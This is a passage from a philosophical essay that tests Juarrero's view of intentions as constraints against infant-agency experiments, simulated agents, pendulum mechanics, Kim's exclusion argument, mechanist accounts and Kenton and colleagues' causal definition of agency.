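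Brain imaging may eventually supply a separate measure of c. *Striatal Activity during Intentional Switching Depends on Pattern Stability* (De Luca, Jantzen and colleagues, 2010) reports the finding stated in its title. The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select and maintain intentional behaviour. If researchers could estimate c from brain activity and then predict a new switching time, they would have better evidence that the term stands for something real. But a causalist would welcome that result at least as much as Juarrero would.

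The model also leaves out how intentions arise, which matters to Juarrero. She holds that they arise through self-organisation in the person, but in the equation ψ simply changes when the switch begins. To learn how an intention arises, we would have to study someone before they have it.

### When does a baby begin to act?

In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) looked for the origin of agency in 16 babies aged three to four months. Each baby lay in a crib under a mobile that a motor could turn. During one phase, two ribbons connected the baby's foot to a sensor, so that a stronger kick made the mobile turn faster.

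| Phase | What makes the mobile turn | Average foot movement per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, up to 2 minutes | Nothing | About 9 metres |
| Uncoupled, up to 2 minutes | The experimenter | 6.07 metres |
| Tethered, up to 6 minutes | The baby's foot | 6.42 metres in the first minute, 10.12 in the most active |
| Untethered, up to 2 minutes | Nothing | 10.30 metres |

(The baseline figure is an estimate based on the reported fall of 34% when the experimenter began to turn the mobile.)

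Sloan and colleagues take a sudden increase in kicking as a sign that a baby has discovered that he can move the mobile. To find the moment of discovery, they measured how fast the foot moved over one-minute periods and looked for the steepest increase. In one boy it came about 95 seconds after they attached the ribbons, and his rate of movement nearly doubled. In other babies it came in the middle of the tethered phase or near the end. The researchers interpret the onset of agency as a phase transition, like the switch between finger patterns, in a system that includes the baby and the mobile.

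Their most interesting observation is that babies in the tethered phase typically moved for about three seconds and then kept still for about two. A baby who kicked without stopping couldn't rule out that something else was turning the mobile. In von Wright's account, an experimenter likewise needs to compare what happens when he acts with what happens when he doesn't. The babies need not have planned their pauses, though, since they also tended to freeze whenever the mobile moved.

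The evidence for a phase transition is weaker. The correlation between the movements of the foot and the mobile rose from 0.24 to 0.73 in the tethered phase, but the ribbons would have produced a high correlation whether or not the baby noticed anything. Every record of movement also has a steepest increase somewhere, so finding one doesn't show that the baby made a discovery, although a very sharp increase is more suggestive.

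In the finger experiments, greater fluctuations before the switch were an important sign of a transition. Some of the babies also showed greater fluctuations beforehand, but others showed smaller ones, and the boy's shrank as his transition approached. Sloan and colleagues suggest that shrinking fluctuations reflect increasing certainty and that growing ones reflect exploration or play. Both suggestions are reasonable, but these results can't test the theory if it fits both increases and decreases in fluctuations.

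### Reward, frustration or control?

Psychologists have used mobiles to study infant learning since 1969, and the traditional explanation is that the moving mobile rewards the baby for kicking. Sloan and colleagues reject this because the babies moved less when the experimenter first turned the mobile, and because they kept kicking after losing control of it. But a baby may find a mobile more rewarding when it responds to her, and habits that depend on reward often persist for a while after the reward stops. If the estimated baseline is about right, the babies also moved only slightly more after the researchers removed the ribbons than before they saw the mobile move.

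Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Infants in Control*, suggest that infants may kick out of frustration after their leg is disconnected from the mobile. They cite an earlier study in which the increase in kicking was not specific to the leg that had controlled the mobile. Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, report another objection, that a simulated baby with no model of what its actions cause can reproduce the rise in kicking while the mobile responds.

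Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova (2026) answer part of the criticism in *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect*. They tested 26 three-month-olds in Tajikistan who spent most of each day bound in a traditional cradle. The babies came to kick more with the leg tethered to the mobile than with the free one, and the difference remained after the mobile stopped responding. General excitement or frustration would probably have affected both legs. However, only 14 of the 26 reached the usual standard for learning, one and a half times their baseline rate of kicking, and there was no comparison group without a mobile. The babies also made more unhappy sounds once the mobile stopped responding. This suggests they had expected it to move, but frustration could also explain the sounds.

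Diprossimo and colleagues tried a version with sounds. They put a toy monkey that repeated what it heard in front of 30 babies aged five to six months. The babies made more and more sounds while the monkey answered. When the experimenter switched it off, they showed no statistically significant burst of further sounds. Such a burst would have suggested that they were trying to get the monkey to answer again.

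Bednarski and colleagues looked for control more directly. They showed 45 babies aged six to ten months a picture with toys or other objects in two opposite corners, then covered it with plain colour. Wherever a baby looked, a piece of the cover disappeared. The babies looked towards the corners that hid the objects, and adjusted when the objects were in the other two corners. This resembles the sensitivity Bishop required of action, because the behaviour varies with what would bring about the result. Still, a baby may look at a corner because she remembers seeing a toy there, without trying to uncover it.

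None of these three studies looked for a phase transition, so they don't confirm the 2023 interpretation. *Artificial intelligence detects awareness of functional relation with the environment*, a 2024 study from the same university, used the same four phases and the same number of babies, so it does not look like an independent replication.

If the babies kick because kicking has moved the mobile before, their behaviour fits Larry Wright's formula for acting for the sake of a goal. Reward learning would be enough to produce such behaviour. If researchers did establish a phase transition, they would learn something about how babies come to act on purpose, but a causalist could still say that each baby's new wish to move the mobile causes the next kick.

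### Tracing an action back into the agent

Collier asked Juarrero where the information behind an action begins. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) examined a similar question in simulated agents simple enough for a complete causal analysis. Each agent moves left or right along the bottom of a grid while blocks fall towards it, and has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. It has up to two sensors, four hidden nodes that can store information, and two motors, all of which are either on or off. The researchers let populations of agents evolve for 30,000 generations, with mutations and more offspring for the more successful agents.

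They then traced actions backwards:

1. They took the state of the motors at one moment, such as the state that moves the agent to the right.
2. They identified which sensors and hidden nodes had caused it one step earlier. Roughly, they looked for the earlier states that the action makes most probable, compared with how probable they would be otherwise.
3. They treated those states as effects and looked for their causes in the same way.
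4. They stopped after 15 steps, or sooner if only sensors were left.

In one example, an agent moves right twice. The same sensor is off both times, but this is one of the causes only the second time. So the same action can have different causes at different times, and a sensor can be one of them by staying off. This analysis doesn't require causes to push anything, yet it uses only earlier states and the rules that connect them to later ones.

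Agents that evolved with only one sensor had to remember more to make up for the missing one, and hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the causes of their actions. Agents with two sensors and a harder set of blocks did not show this larger share, but in both groups the chains of causes lasted longer inside the agent than they did in agents with an easier task. The comparison for the one-sensor group includes only the 11 of 50 agents that learned to do the task well.

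This gives a useful meaning to the idea that an action comes from within, but only as a matter of degree. A hidden node may be on because a sensor detected a block some time earlier, and Juel and colleagues traced causes back only 15 steps. They might have found more outside causes if they had gone further. They also acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether the causes of a cause always count as causes of its effect. Their method also assumes a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, because they decided in advance which nodes belonged to the agent.

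A follow-up, *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020), comes closer to Juarrero's claims about wholes. It describes a simulated agent at two scales, as seven larger parts and as 72 simple logic gates. Four steps of the gates make up one step of the larger parts. The researchers found causes for parts of an action among the gates, but they found a cause for the action as a whole only at the larger scale.

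This result relies on a version of the interventionist approach, which a causalist could also use. It depends on a rule that a combined event can have a cause in addition to the causes of its parts. The gates still determine everything the agent does, so someone who thinks the causes of the parts already explain the whole action has little reason to accept that rule.

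## Do constraints do anything that forces and mechanisms do not?

The finger experiments could not show whether an intention is a constraint or an ordinary cause, because both descriptions lead to the same equation. Whether the two descriptions conflict depends on what a constraint does. Juarrero denies that only forceful impacts are causes, and holds that constraints bring about effects in another way. The concept of a constraint comes from mechanics, so a pendulum is a fair test of her claim.

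### A strong pull that does no work

Suppose a 1 kg ball hangs from a light, rigid rod 1 metre long. Someone lifts the ball until the rod is horizontal and lets go. The rod is a constraint, since it keeps the ball exactly 1 metre from the pivot. We can calculate how hard it pulls when the ball reaches the lowest point:

1. The ball has come down 1 metre, so gravity has done 1 × 9.8 × 1 = 9.8 joules of work on it.
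2. If the rod does no work, all of this becomes energy of motion. So ½ × 1 × v² = 9.8, and the speed v is about 4.43 metres per second.
3. To keep a 1 kg ball moving at this speed in a circle of radius 1 metre takes an inward force of 1 × v²/1 = 19.6 newtons.
4. At the lowest point, inward means upward. The rod has to supply these 19.6 newtons and also hold up the ball's weight of 9.8 newtons, so it pulls with 29.4 newtons.

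The rod does no work because a force does work only if the object moves some way along the line of the force, and the ball always moves at right angles to the rod. Without the rod, the ball would still reach 4.43 metres per second after falling a metre, but it would be moving straight down instead of sideways.

So a constraint can exert a considerable force without transferring energy, which is normal in mechanics. *Constraints classification* defines an ideal constraint as one that produces no net power. SIGGRAPH's *Physically Based Modeling* (1997), a set of course notes on computer graphics, treats constraints the same way. The program it describes adds up the ordinary forces on each particle, then calculates and adds the constraint forces, which must neither supply nor remove energy.

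Juarrero has described efficient causes in several ways. In her summary of *Dynamics in Action*, Juarrero explains Aristotle's efficient cause as "the force that brings the thing into being", and the modern version as a collision. In an essay on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, Juarrero speaks of "forceful impact" and describes the influence of constraints as "decoupled from energetic considerations". More recently she has described efficient causes as those that transfer energy like billiard balls. These descriptions agree about billiard balls but not about the rod:

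| If an efficient cause is … | … is the rod one? |
|---|---|
| Something that exerts force | Yes, up to 29.4 newtons |
| Something that transfers energy | No, as long as its length and pivot stay fixed |
| A separate event that comes before its effect | No, it is there throughout the swing |
| Whatever brings a change about | Yes, since without it the ball would fall straight down |

If efficient causes are whatever exerts force, the claim that constraints cause without force is false of the rod. It is also false of any constraint that changes how an arm moves, because by Newton's second law a body's motion changes only if a net force acts on it. Defining efficient causes as separate earlier events doesn't do much better at distinguishing constraints from forces, because gravity is clearly a force and it also acts throughout the swing. Only the definition in terms of energy avoids these problems.

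Even this definition has exceptions. Suppose somebody pulls the rod up through the pivot by 1 centimetre just as the ball passes the lowest point. The ball moves slightly in the direction of the pull, so the rod does about 29.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.3 joules of work. A child standing on a swing gains height in a similar way, by straightening her legs at the lowest point. An intention would also have to be a changing constraint, so we can't assume that it transfers no energy. Still, the definition captures a real difference, because the energy that lifts Anna's arm comes from her food by way of her muscles, and the nerve impulses that control the muscles supply almost none of it.

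The rod's rigidity is also an idealisation. *Constrained dynamics*, a set of university slides, gives two reasons not to model a bead on a wire as held there by a spring. A weak spring doesn't hold the bead in place, and a strong one makes the motion awkward to calculate. But a real rod is rather like a very strong spring. If it were made of steel with a cross-section of 5 square millimetres, a pull of 29.4 newtons would stretch it by about 0.03 millimetres, and the forces between its atoms would resist any further stretching. Treating the rod as a constraint lets physicists avoid tracking its atoms, but it doesn't add a new kind of influence to the forces between those atoms.

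### Bunge's objection

Juarrero could accept all this about rods and reply that she is mainly interested in another kind of constraint, the influence of an organised whole on its own parts. The Argentine philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge denied that wholes have such influence. He was responding to claims like Dewan's that entrainment, in which oscillating things fall into a common rhythm, is a property of the whole system and controls the system's parts. As Juarrero reports his argument, a level of organisation is not a thing but a set of things, and therefore a concept. A concept can't command or obey anything, so "all talk of interlevel action is elliptical or metaphorical".

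Juarrero answers that complex systems theory has proved Bunge wrong, because the relations between levels are real and not just a matter of how we describe things. When a system reorganises itself, new kinds of causes begin to operate. She grants that wholes do not act on their parts by force and are not something other than their parts. But she thinks anyone who concludes that wholes therefore have no influence is assuming that all causes work like collisions between billiard balls, which is the point at issue.

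Juarrero can easily answer part of Bunge's argument by saying that she is talking about particular wholes, not levels. A hurricane can damage a house even though the set of all hurricanes can't. Her charge that he begs the question is less convincing, because his reason, at least as she quotes it, does not mention collisions. Her concession that a whole is nothing other than its parts also raises a problem, even if causes need not be collisions. If Anna's greeting is the organised activity of her eyes, arm, voice and brain, it is hard to see how it could also influence that activity.

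### What is left for the whole to do?

The American philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this difficulty into what philosophers call the exclusion argument. Applied to Anna's wave, it goes roughly as follows:

1. When Anna's arm goes up, some physical event, such as a pattern of activity in her brain, is sufficient to cause it.
2. Her intention to greet her neighbour depends on what happens in her brain, but it is not the same thing as that pattern of activity, since a different pattern could have carried out the same intention.
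3. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except by coincidence, as when bullets from two gunmen hit a man at the same moment.
4. Anna's wave is not a coincidence of that kind.
5. So the pattern of activity causes her arm to rise, and her intention does not.

In her essay on Polanyi, Juarrero says that top-down causation by constraints is "all one needs to refute" Kim's position. She adds that constraints do not violate the conservation of energy. But Kim doesn't mention energy in his argument, which relies on the claim that physical events have sufficient physical causes. A cause that supplied no energy could still conflict with that claim.

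A historical parallel is the view, which Leibniz attributed to Descartes, that the mind can change the direction in which matter moves without changing the total amount of motion. Leibniz objected that nature also conserves momentum, which has a direction. The pendulum illustrates his point. The ball moves sideways at the bottom only because the rod has pulled it sideways, and the rod has also pulled the pivot, and the earth it is attached to, the other way. An influence that only changed the direction of motion would therefore still have to appear in the physical account.

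Juarrero doesn't believe in a separate mind, and she doesn't want to deny that physical events have physical causes. She would more naturally reject the second step. She says that the higher-level dynamics of a chemical system "are the operations of the lower level, now newly or differently constrained". If Anna's intention is likewise the organised activity of her brain, there is no second cause to exclude it. Kim himself accepted that wholes can do things their parts can't. A ten-kilogram table, for example, can crush something that none of its molecules could. But if the intention is the organised activity, it does nothing beyond what that activity does.

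### The interventionist answer

Followers of Woodward question the third step. On their view, we find out whether something is a cause by asking whether changing it would change the effect, and not by asking whether something else was sufficient. Suppose we could alter Anna's brain in two ways:

| What we change | Does she still wave? |
|---|---|
| We replace the pattern of activity with another that carries out the same intention | Yes |
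| We replace her intention to greet her neighbour with an intention to avoid him | No |

Since the intention makes a difference and the details of the pattern don't, Kim's argument doesn't show that the intention has no effect. If anything, the detailed pattern includes more detail than matters, like the card's exact shade, scarlet, when the pigeon would have pecked any shade of red.

An intervention on Anna's intention is supposed to affect her arm only through that intention, but nobody can change her intention without changing her brain, which also affects her arm. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner therefore objected that interventions on mental states are impossible by Woodward's definition. Woodward replied by relaxing the definition so that an intervention may also change whatever its target depends on non-causally. This is reasonable, because we say that heating a gas burst a balloon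 even though we can't heat the gas without making its molecules move faster. But the relaxed test can't show that an intention does anything beyond what the brain does, since no experiment could change the intention while holding the brain fixed.

Woodward also makes a weaker claim about wholes than Juarrero does. According to Amin's *The Philosopher's Error*, Woodward agrees that it is incoherent to speak of a whole causally affecting its parts, but he thinks that a variable describing a whole can affect a variable describing one of its parts. For example, the membrane of a nerve cell contains channels through which charged particles pass. The voltage across the whole membrane influences how easily the channels let particles through, and the channels respond after a very short delay. The channels also affect the voltage, but we can assign each change its own time, so the causation is not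 circular.

Amin finds it odd to say that the variables are causally related while the membrane and its channels are not. This seems only mildly odd, because a channel is part of the membrane but its conductance is not part of the voltage, and causation requires the variables, not the objects, to be distinct. Juarrero could accept Woodward's version and say that a fact about Anna as a whole at one moment affects what her arm does at the next, but a causalist can say that too.

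### Hal plays tennis

Philosophers often called the new mechanists hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by finding the parts and activities that produce it and showing how they are organised. Craver and Bechtel (2007) apply this approach to cases in which a whole seems to act on its parts, in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*. They say that something is at a lower level than a mechanism only if it is a component of it. A virus that kills a general is much smaller than she is, but it isn't one of her components, so the killing is ordinary causation between a small thing and a large one.

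In their main example, Hal begins a game of tennis, and his muscle cells soon start to use more glucose. It looks as though the man's playing has acted on his cells. Craver and Bechtel describe what happens like this, in outline:

1. Hal starts to play. His playing consists partly of activity at the junctions between his nerves and muscles.
2. The nerve signals make his muscle cells contract. This uses up ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy, and turns it into another molecule, ADP.
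3. The extra ADP allows the reactions that break down glucose to go ahead.
4. His cells therefore take up and use more glucose.

The first step is a non-causal relation between a whole and some of its parts, and the other steps are ordinary causation between parts of Hal. Once we have described these steps, there is no further influence of Hal's playing on his cells to describe. Craver and Bechtel treat causation from parts to wholes in the same way. If a heart attack stops a general's circulation and then all her other bodily functions, it doesn't also have to cause her death, because her death consists in those functions stopping.

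They give several reasons for refusing to call the link between whole and parts causal. Causes and effects are supposed to be distinct, but a whole overlaps with its parts. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that my saying a sentence does not cause me to say the first half of it. Kim also worried that causation between levels would be circular if it were simultaneous. If a part has a property because of what the whole is like at that moment, and the whole is like that because of the part, then neither could come about until the other had. Allowing a delay could avoid this circle. But causation also usually runs one way, from cause to effect, whereas the supposed influence between levels runs both ways.

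Craver and Bechtel admit that none of these arguments is decisive, since someone could adopt a broader notion of cause. They explain that the broader notion is tempting because some experiments look like tests of causation upwards and downwards. Experimenters damage a part of the brain and watch what happens to the person's behaviour, or give a person a task and watch what happens in part of the brain. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* describes such experiments as exploiting a mixture of causal and non-causal components. The task affects the inputs to the whole system, the inputs affect some of its parts, and these affect the part the experimenter is watching. *Mechanisms and Downward Causation* also accepts both components, but argues that the account needs changes to deal with apparent downward causation.

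The analysis fits Anna's wave quite well. Her decision to greet her neighbour consists partly of activity in some regions of her brain, which causes activity in others and then in her muscles. The analysis also fits the chemical loop that replaces one kind of molecule, C, with another, D, that works better. Juarrero says that the loop as a whole selects D by a standard of its own. Suppose we start with 99 loops with C, which double every 10 hours, and one with D, which doubles every 8. If materials don't run out, after 20 days the loops with C will have doubled 48 times and those with D 60 times, so the loops with D will outnumber the others by 2¹²/99, or about 41 to 1. D has replaced C because it works better, but each step is an ordinary reaction between molecules.

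*Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* argues that leading versions of the mechanistic approach, including Craver and Bechtel's, are too restrictive about what counts as a good explanation. One example is the starburst amacrine cell in the retina, whose branches seem to owe their function partly to constraints from cells that are not components of them. If so, scientists need to study a mechanism's surroundings as well as its parts. This supports Juarrero's emphasis on context, but it does not support top-down causation, because the constraining cells are on the same level as the cell they constrain.

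### Do the finger equations explain anything?

In a related criticism of dynamical models, David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that such a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or features of a mechanism, and its equations correspond to causal relations among them. One of their examples was the model of the two moving fingers. It predicts the point at which people will lose the anti-phase pattern, but the numbers a and b don't stand for anything in particular in the brain or the muscles. On their view, the equation describes the switch very accurately but doesn't explain it.

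In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) explains that mechanists object to models that state only which inputs lead to which outputs, because such models treat the system as a black box. She finds the mechanists' own standards for explanation plausible but incomplete.

Nigel Stepp, Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey defended dynamical models in a reply, also in 2011. They argued that a model explains behaviour if it brings the behaviour under a general law, predicts new observations and shows what would happen in other conditions. This is Hempel's covering-law model again, so the defence is awkward for Juarrero, who thinks that deduction from laws can't explain how a complex system reorganises itself.

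The reply seems right about some questions. Galileo's law explains how long a stone takes to fall without mentioning the earth's mass. Similarly, the finger model explains why speeding up disrupts only one of the two patterns. It doesn't explain why b/a falls as the fingers move faster, and to learn that we would have to study nerves and muscles. Kaplan and Craver are therefore right that something is missing, but the model still explains something. Likewise, an account of Anna's greeting in terms of valleys and ridges may show that her intention makes turning away unstable without showing how it does so.

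### The switch and the wire

In 1988 Fred Dretske drew a distinction that captures much of what Juarrero wants to say about constraints without giving up ordinary causes. Ross, in *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences*, explains it with an example like Dretske's, in which an electrical switch can be wired either to a bell or to a lamp:

| | The wire leads to the bell | The wire leads to the lamp |
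|---|---|---|
| Switch on | The bell rings | The lamp lights |
| Switch off | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

Dretske calls turning the switch a triggering cause, since it determines whether anything happens, and moving the wire a structuring cause, which determines what the switch does when it is turned. Strictly, he was interested in whatever had made the system respond to this trigger in this way, so here he would also want to know why the electrician ran the wire to the bell.

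The sight of her neighbour across the street triggers Anna's wave. If she had intended to avoid him, the same sight would have made her turn away. Like the wire, her intention determines what the trigger leads to. This explains how an intention can matter to a movement without being the last event before it. It also clarifies the idea that an intention makes her behaviour sensitive to context, since the intention connects each thing she might see with something she would do.

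Von Wright's account of obeying an order has the same structure, with learning the language as the structuring cause and the sounds as the trigger. For Dretske, what an animal has learned can explain why one of its internal states now causes a certain movement. So when a dog has learned to open a window, its earlier successes are structuring causes of its next push.

But a structuring cause is still an efficient cause in the traditional sense. The electrician had to move the wire, and Anna's decision had to change something in her brain. An intention can also be both a triggering and a structuring cause. If Anna has been waiting for the right moment and decides to wave *now*, her decision triggers the movement and determines that it will be a wave.

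### Valves and governors

William Bechtel, who had helped make the case against top-down causes, came to think that mechanists had neglected constraints. In *Rethinking Causality in Biological and Neural Mechanisms*, Winning and Bechtel (2018) begin with a gap in the mechanistic approach. Mechanists explain a causal process by dividing it into smaller ones. The division has to stop somewhere, and wherever it stops, it leaves causes whose effects nobody has explained. They don't think Woodward's theory can fill the gap, because he has said it is only about how we think, learn and reason about causes. They propose instead that a thing has its causal powers because of the constraints that hold its parts together, and cite Juarrero as one of several philosophers who had already suggested this.

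Like Juarrero, Winning and Bechtel think that constraints can make new movements possible. A skeleton does this by giving the muscles something to pull on, and an enzyme's rigid shape lets it redirect forces. Winning and Bechtel stress that we can't learn from the laws of force which constraints exist. In the plane of a pendulum's swing, we need two numbers to give the position of a free ball. If a rigid rod holds the ball, we need only the rod's angle, but we have to look to know that there is a rod.

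This is true, but Hempel and Oppenheim's model already included such facts among the particular conditions. And a constraint doesn't obviously end the search for causes at a smaller scale. Winning and Bechtel count the bonds between atoms as constraints, yet physicists explain those bonds by electrical forces and quantum mechanics. The laws leave open how the atoms happen to be arranged.

Winning and Bechtel's account of control is more useful for understanding action. Some constraints are fixed, like the shape of a lever, while others are flexible, like the points on a railway line. Controlling a mechanism means altering its flexible constraints while it runs. Their example is the governor that James Watt designed for the steam engine, which works by negative feedback. When the engine speeds up, weighted arms on a spindle swing further out and partly close the steam valve, so the engine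 slows down. The steam supplies the energy, and the valve determines how much steam gets through. Similarly, in Hal's muscles, an enzyme near the start of the pathway that breaks down glucose works more slowly when there is plenty of ATP, so his cells don't waste glucose when he is resting.

Winning and Bechtel add that a controller doesn't have to direct everything a mechanism does, and usually modifies a process that is already running, often by holding it back. Controllers can also control one another, so no single one has to control all the rest. This account fits the example of Anna's tray of drinks. Her reflexes would keep her upright whatever she intended, and her intention to reach her guests modifies what her reflexes and habits do. An intention might well guide movements in this way without supplying the energy for them.

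But Winning and Bechtel say that control is a causal relation, though controlling a process involves more than producing a result. Every step in Watt's governor involves forces, and the arms do a little work when they move the valve. In *Organisms Need Mechanisms; Mechanisms Need Organisms*, Bechtel and Bich describe mechanisms as sets of constraints on the flow of free energy (energy available to do work). Some of these constraints are flexible, and other mechanisms can act on them. If they are right, it is a mistake to ask whether Anna's intention works as a constraint or through a mechanism, because mechanisms are made up of constraints.

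### Are constraints a kind of cause?

Marc Lange argues that explanations by constraint are never causal. If a mother fails to divide 23 whole strawberries equally among her three children, the explanation is that 23 isn't divisible by 3. This makes success impossible in a stronger sense than any law of nature could. We can't change anything to see what would happen if 23 were divisible by 3, so Lange concludes that interventionists can't account for such explanations.

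Ross agrees about the strawberries but not about the constraints that biologists and social scientists study. A clot that forms in a large leg vein often blocks a vessel in the lungs, rather than the liver or brain, because the veins lead there. If they led to another organ, the clot would damage that organ instead. The veins therefore make a difference to where the damage occurs, and the clot makes a difference to whether it occurs. The pendulum involves both a mathematical fact and a physical one. A ball at a fixed distance from a pivot moves in a circle as a matter of geometry, but the rod keeps that distance fixed physically, and cutting the rod would change this.

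Ross also applies the idea to people. Poorer people in the United States are more likely to eat an unhealthy diet. If they have no shop with fresh food within reach and little money or time to travel, the limited options explain their diet more than their choices do, although some observers put it down to those choices. Ross suggests that we tend to overlook such causes because they are hard to change and change slowly.

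She gives four marks by which we can recognise a causal constraint. Veins have all of them, but Anna's intention fits less well:

| Mark of a causal constraint | The veins that carry a clot | Anna's intention to greet her neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| It limits the possible outcomes | The clot can reach the lungs but not the liver | She is unlikely to turn away, but she still could |
| It is external to the process it limits | The veins are not part of the blood | It is external only if it is separate from her movements |
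| It is relatively fixed | Veins change much more slowly than the blood moves | It lasts longer than each movement, but she can drop it at any moment |
| It guides and does not trigger | Nothing happens until a clot forms | It guides her wave and may also trigger it |

Anna's skeleton, her habits and the layout of the street fit Ross's sense of "constraint" better. The second mark, externality, is especially difficult for Juarrero because she insists that a whole is *not* external to its parts. Ross therefore shows that some constraints are causes, but not the ones Juarrero needs for top-down causation.

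Amin tries to close this gap by using Ross's account against Craver and Bechtel. Amin's example is a study by Weninger and colleagues of the brain's structural connectome, the network of physical connections between its regions. They compared a model of the real network with one whose connections they had rearranged at random. In the model of the real network, the brain needed less energy to move from one state of activity to another, particularly to statistically rare states. Amin concludes that the connectome as a whole constrains the mechanisms that make it up, and that this is a case of a whole causing changes in its own parts.

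The study is good evidence that the wiring of a brain affects its activity. But the activity isn't part of the wiring, so Craver and Bechtel can treat this as ordinary causation between two different things. Amin even describes the connectome as external to the states it constrains, as Ross's second mark requires. Amin also says that constraining causes work in both directions, whereas Ross says that the veins determine where the blood goes but the blood doesn't determine where the veins go. Ross seems too strict here. As Winning and Bechtel point out, the banks of a river direct the water, and the water slowly wears away the banks. But that takes time, so it is a series of causes and effects rather than a whole acting on its parts at a single moment.

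### How could a whole have an influence of its own?

Juarrero and the mechanists still disagree about emergence, the appearance of new properties in organised wholes. She regards the chemical loop's replacement of one molecule with another as strong emergence. Craver and Bechtel use this term for properties that no mechanism explains, and they leave open whether any exist. If any do, they say, a defender of top-down causation has to explain why such a property's influence on the parts would be more unusual than causation between two distinct properties. But Juarrero can't easily accept that her view involves causation between distinct properties while also holding that the whole is nothing other than its parts.

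Juarrero's view would gain support if the molecules in a large system moved differently from how the laws they obey in small groups imply, even after accounting for their exact arrangement and everything acting on the system from outside. The organisation of the whole would then have an influence that forces between the parts could not explain. None of her physical examples is like this. Physicists can calculate when convection begins from the ordinary equations for fluids and heat, and chemists model the mixture that changes colour with equations for its reaction rates. Nobody can do such a calculation for a brain, so the question remains open there, though the simpler cases give little reason to expect a different answer.

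The case for describing intentions as constraints doesn't depend on that answer. Someone who knew all the forces in Anna's body could in principle work out that her arm was about to rise. But they would have to redo the whole calculation to find out what she would have done if her neighbour had been looking the other way, and redo it again to find out what she would have done if a bus had come between her and her neighbour. A friend who knows that Anna intends to greet her neighbour can say at once that she would have called out in the first case and waited for the bus to pass in the second.

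## Can a machine's goals be defined and tested in causal terms?

A friend who knows Anna's purpose can say what she would have done in other circumstances, because he can work out which movement would then have served it. In *Discovering Agents*, the AI researchers Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base a definition of agency on this connection. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does, if its actions affected the world differently. They contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water very well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

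### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, and otherwise on the left. The mouse has a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% chance of getting the cheese if it heads right, and a 30% chance if it heads left.

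An ordinary causal diagram of this has one arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a second row (in capitals here) for the rules that govern each of these things:

```
     +-------------------------------------------+
     |                                           |
     v                                           |
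  POLICY  <------------  ICE                  CHEESE
     |                    |                      |
     v                    v                      v
  choice  ----------->  position  ----------->  cheese or no cheese
```

ICE stands for how often the mouse slips, and CHEESE for how often the cheese is on each side. The arrows from these to POLICY mean that the mouse would choose differently if we changed the ice or the usual place of the cheese. The upper row describes lasting conditions, which the mouse can learn about over many trials, so these arrows don't run backwards in time, even though the mouse chooses before it slips. If an experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, the mouse has no chance to adapt, and the experimenter learns nothing about its policy.

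| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that heads right in the first and last of these situations, and left in the other two, is responding to both the ice and the cheese. To find out whether it also values its position for its own sake, we can give out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. We can also arrange for the mouse's choice to have no effect on where it goes. If it then no longer responds to any changes, it was adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

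Kenton and colleagues identify the mouse's goal by what its policy responds to, without looking for a state inside the mouse, and their diagram does not include an intention. They also require the variables in a diagram to be logically independent, which is close to Hume's condition for causes. The condition is easy to meet here, because we can describe without contradiction a mouse that always heads left, wherever the cheese is.

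However, the results depend on which variables we include. If we leave the cheese out of the diagram, the method identifies the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables.

The test also assumes that the mouse knows about the changes. If we move the cheese and the mouse still goes right, it may not care about cheese, or it may not have noticed the move. To tell which, we have to know what it believes, and von Wright would point out that we can learn this only by interpreting more of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct diagram, but only by assuming that agents always respond to a change in the best way.

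### Does a thermostat adapt?

Suppose someone replaces Anna's heater with a machine that cools the room. Her thermostat will still switch the machine on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. So the thermostat is not an agent by this definition, though Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would have called its behaviour purposeful. But if its designers had known about the cooling machine, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

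They say the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Engineers usually freeze the policy after training, so it can't adapt to a new world. But if they had trained the program in that world from the start, it would have learned a different policy.

Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent resembles Charles Taylor's laws, though they do not discuss him. Under Taylor's laws, a system does whatever its situation makes necessary for its goal. The thermostat follows such a law only as long as heaters heat. If we required the law to hold even when the system's actions had different effects, the thermostat would fail, and the law would be close to the new definition. The new definition also avoids Taylor's difficulty about airing a room with two windows, because it depends on whether a policy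 would change, not on whether an act was necessary. But Taylor wanted to know whether a deeper mechanism explained the law. For Kenton and colleagues, the mouse is an agent however completely physiologists can explain its movements, which is closer to von Wright's view.

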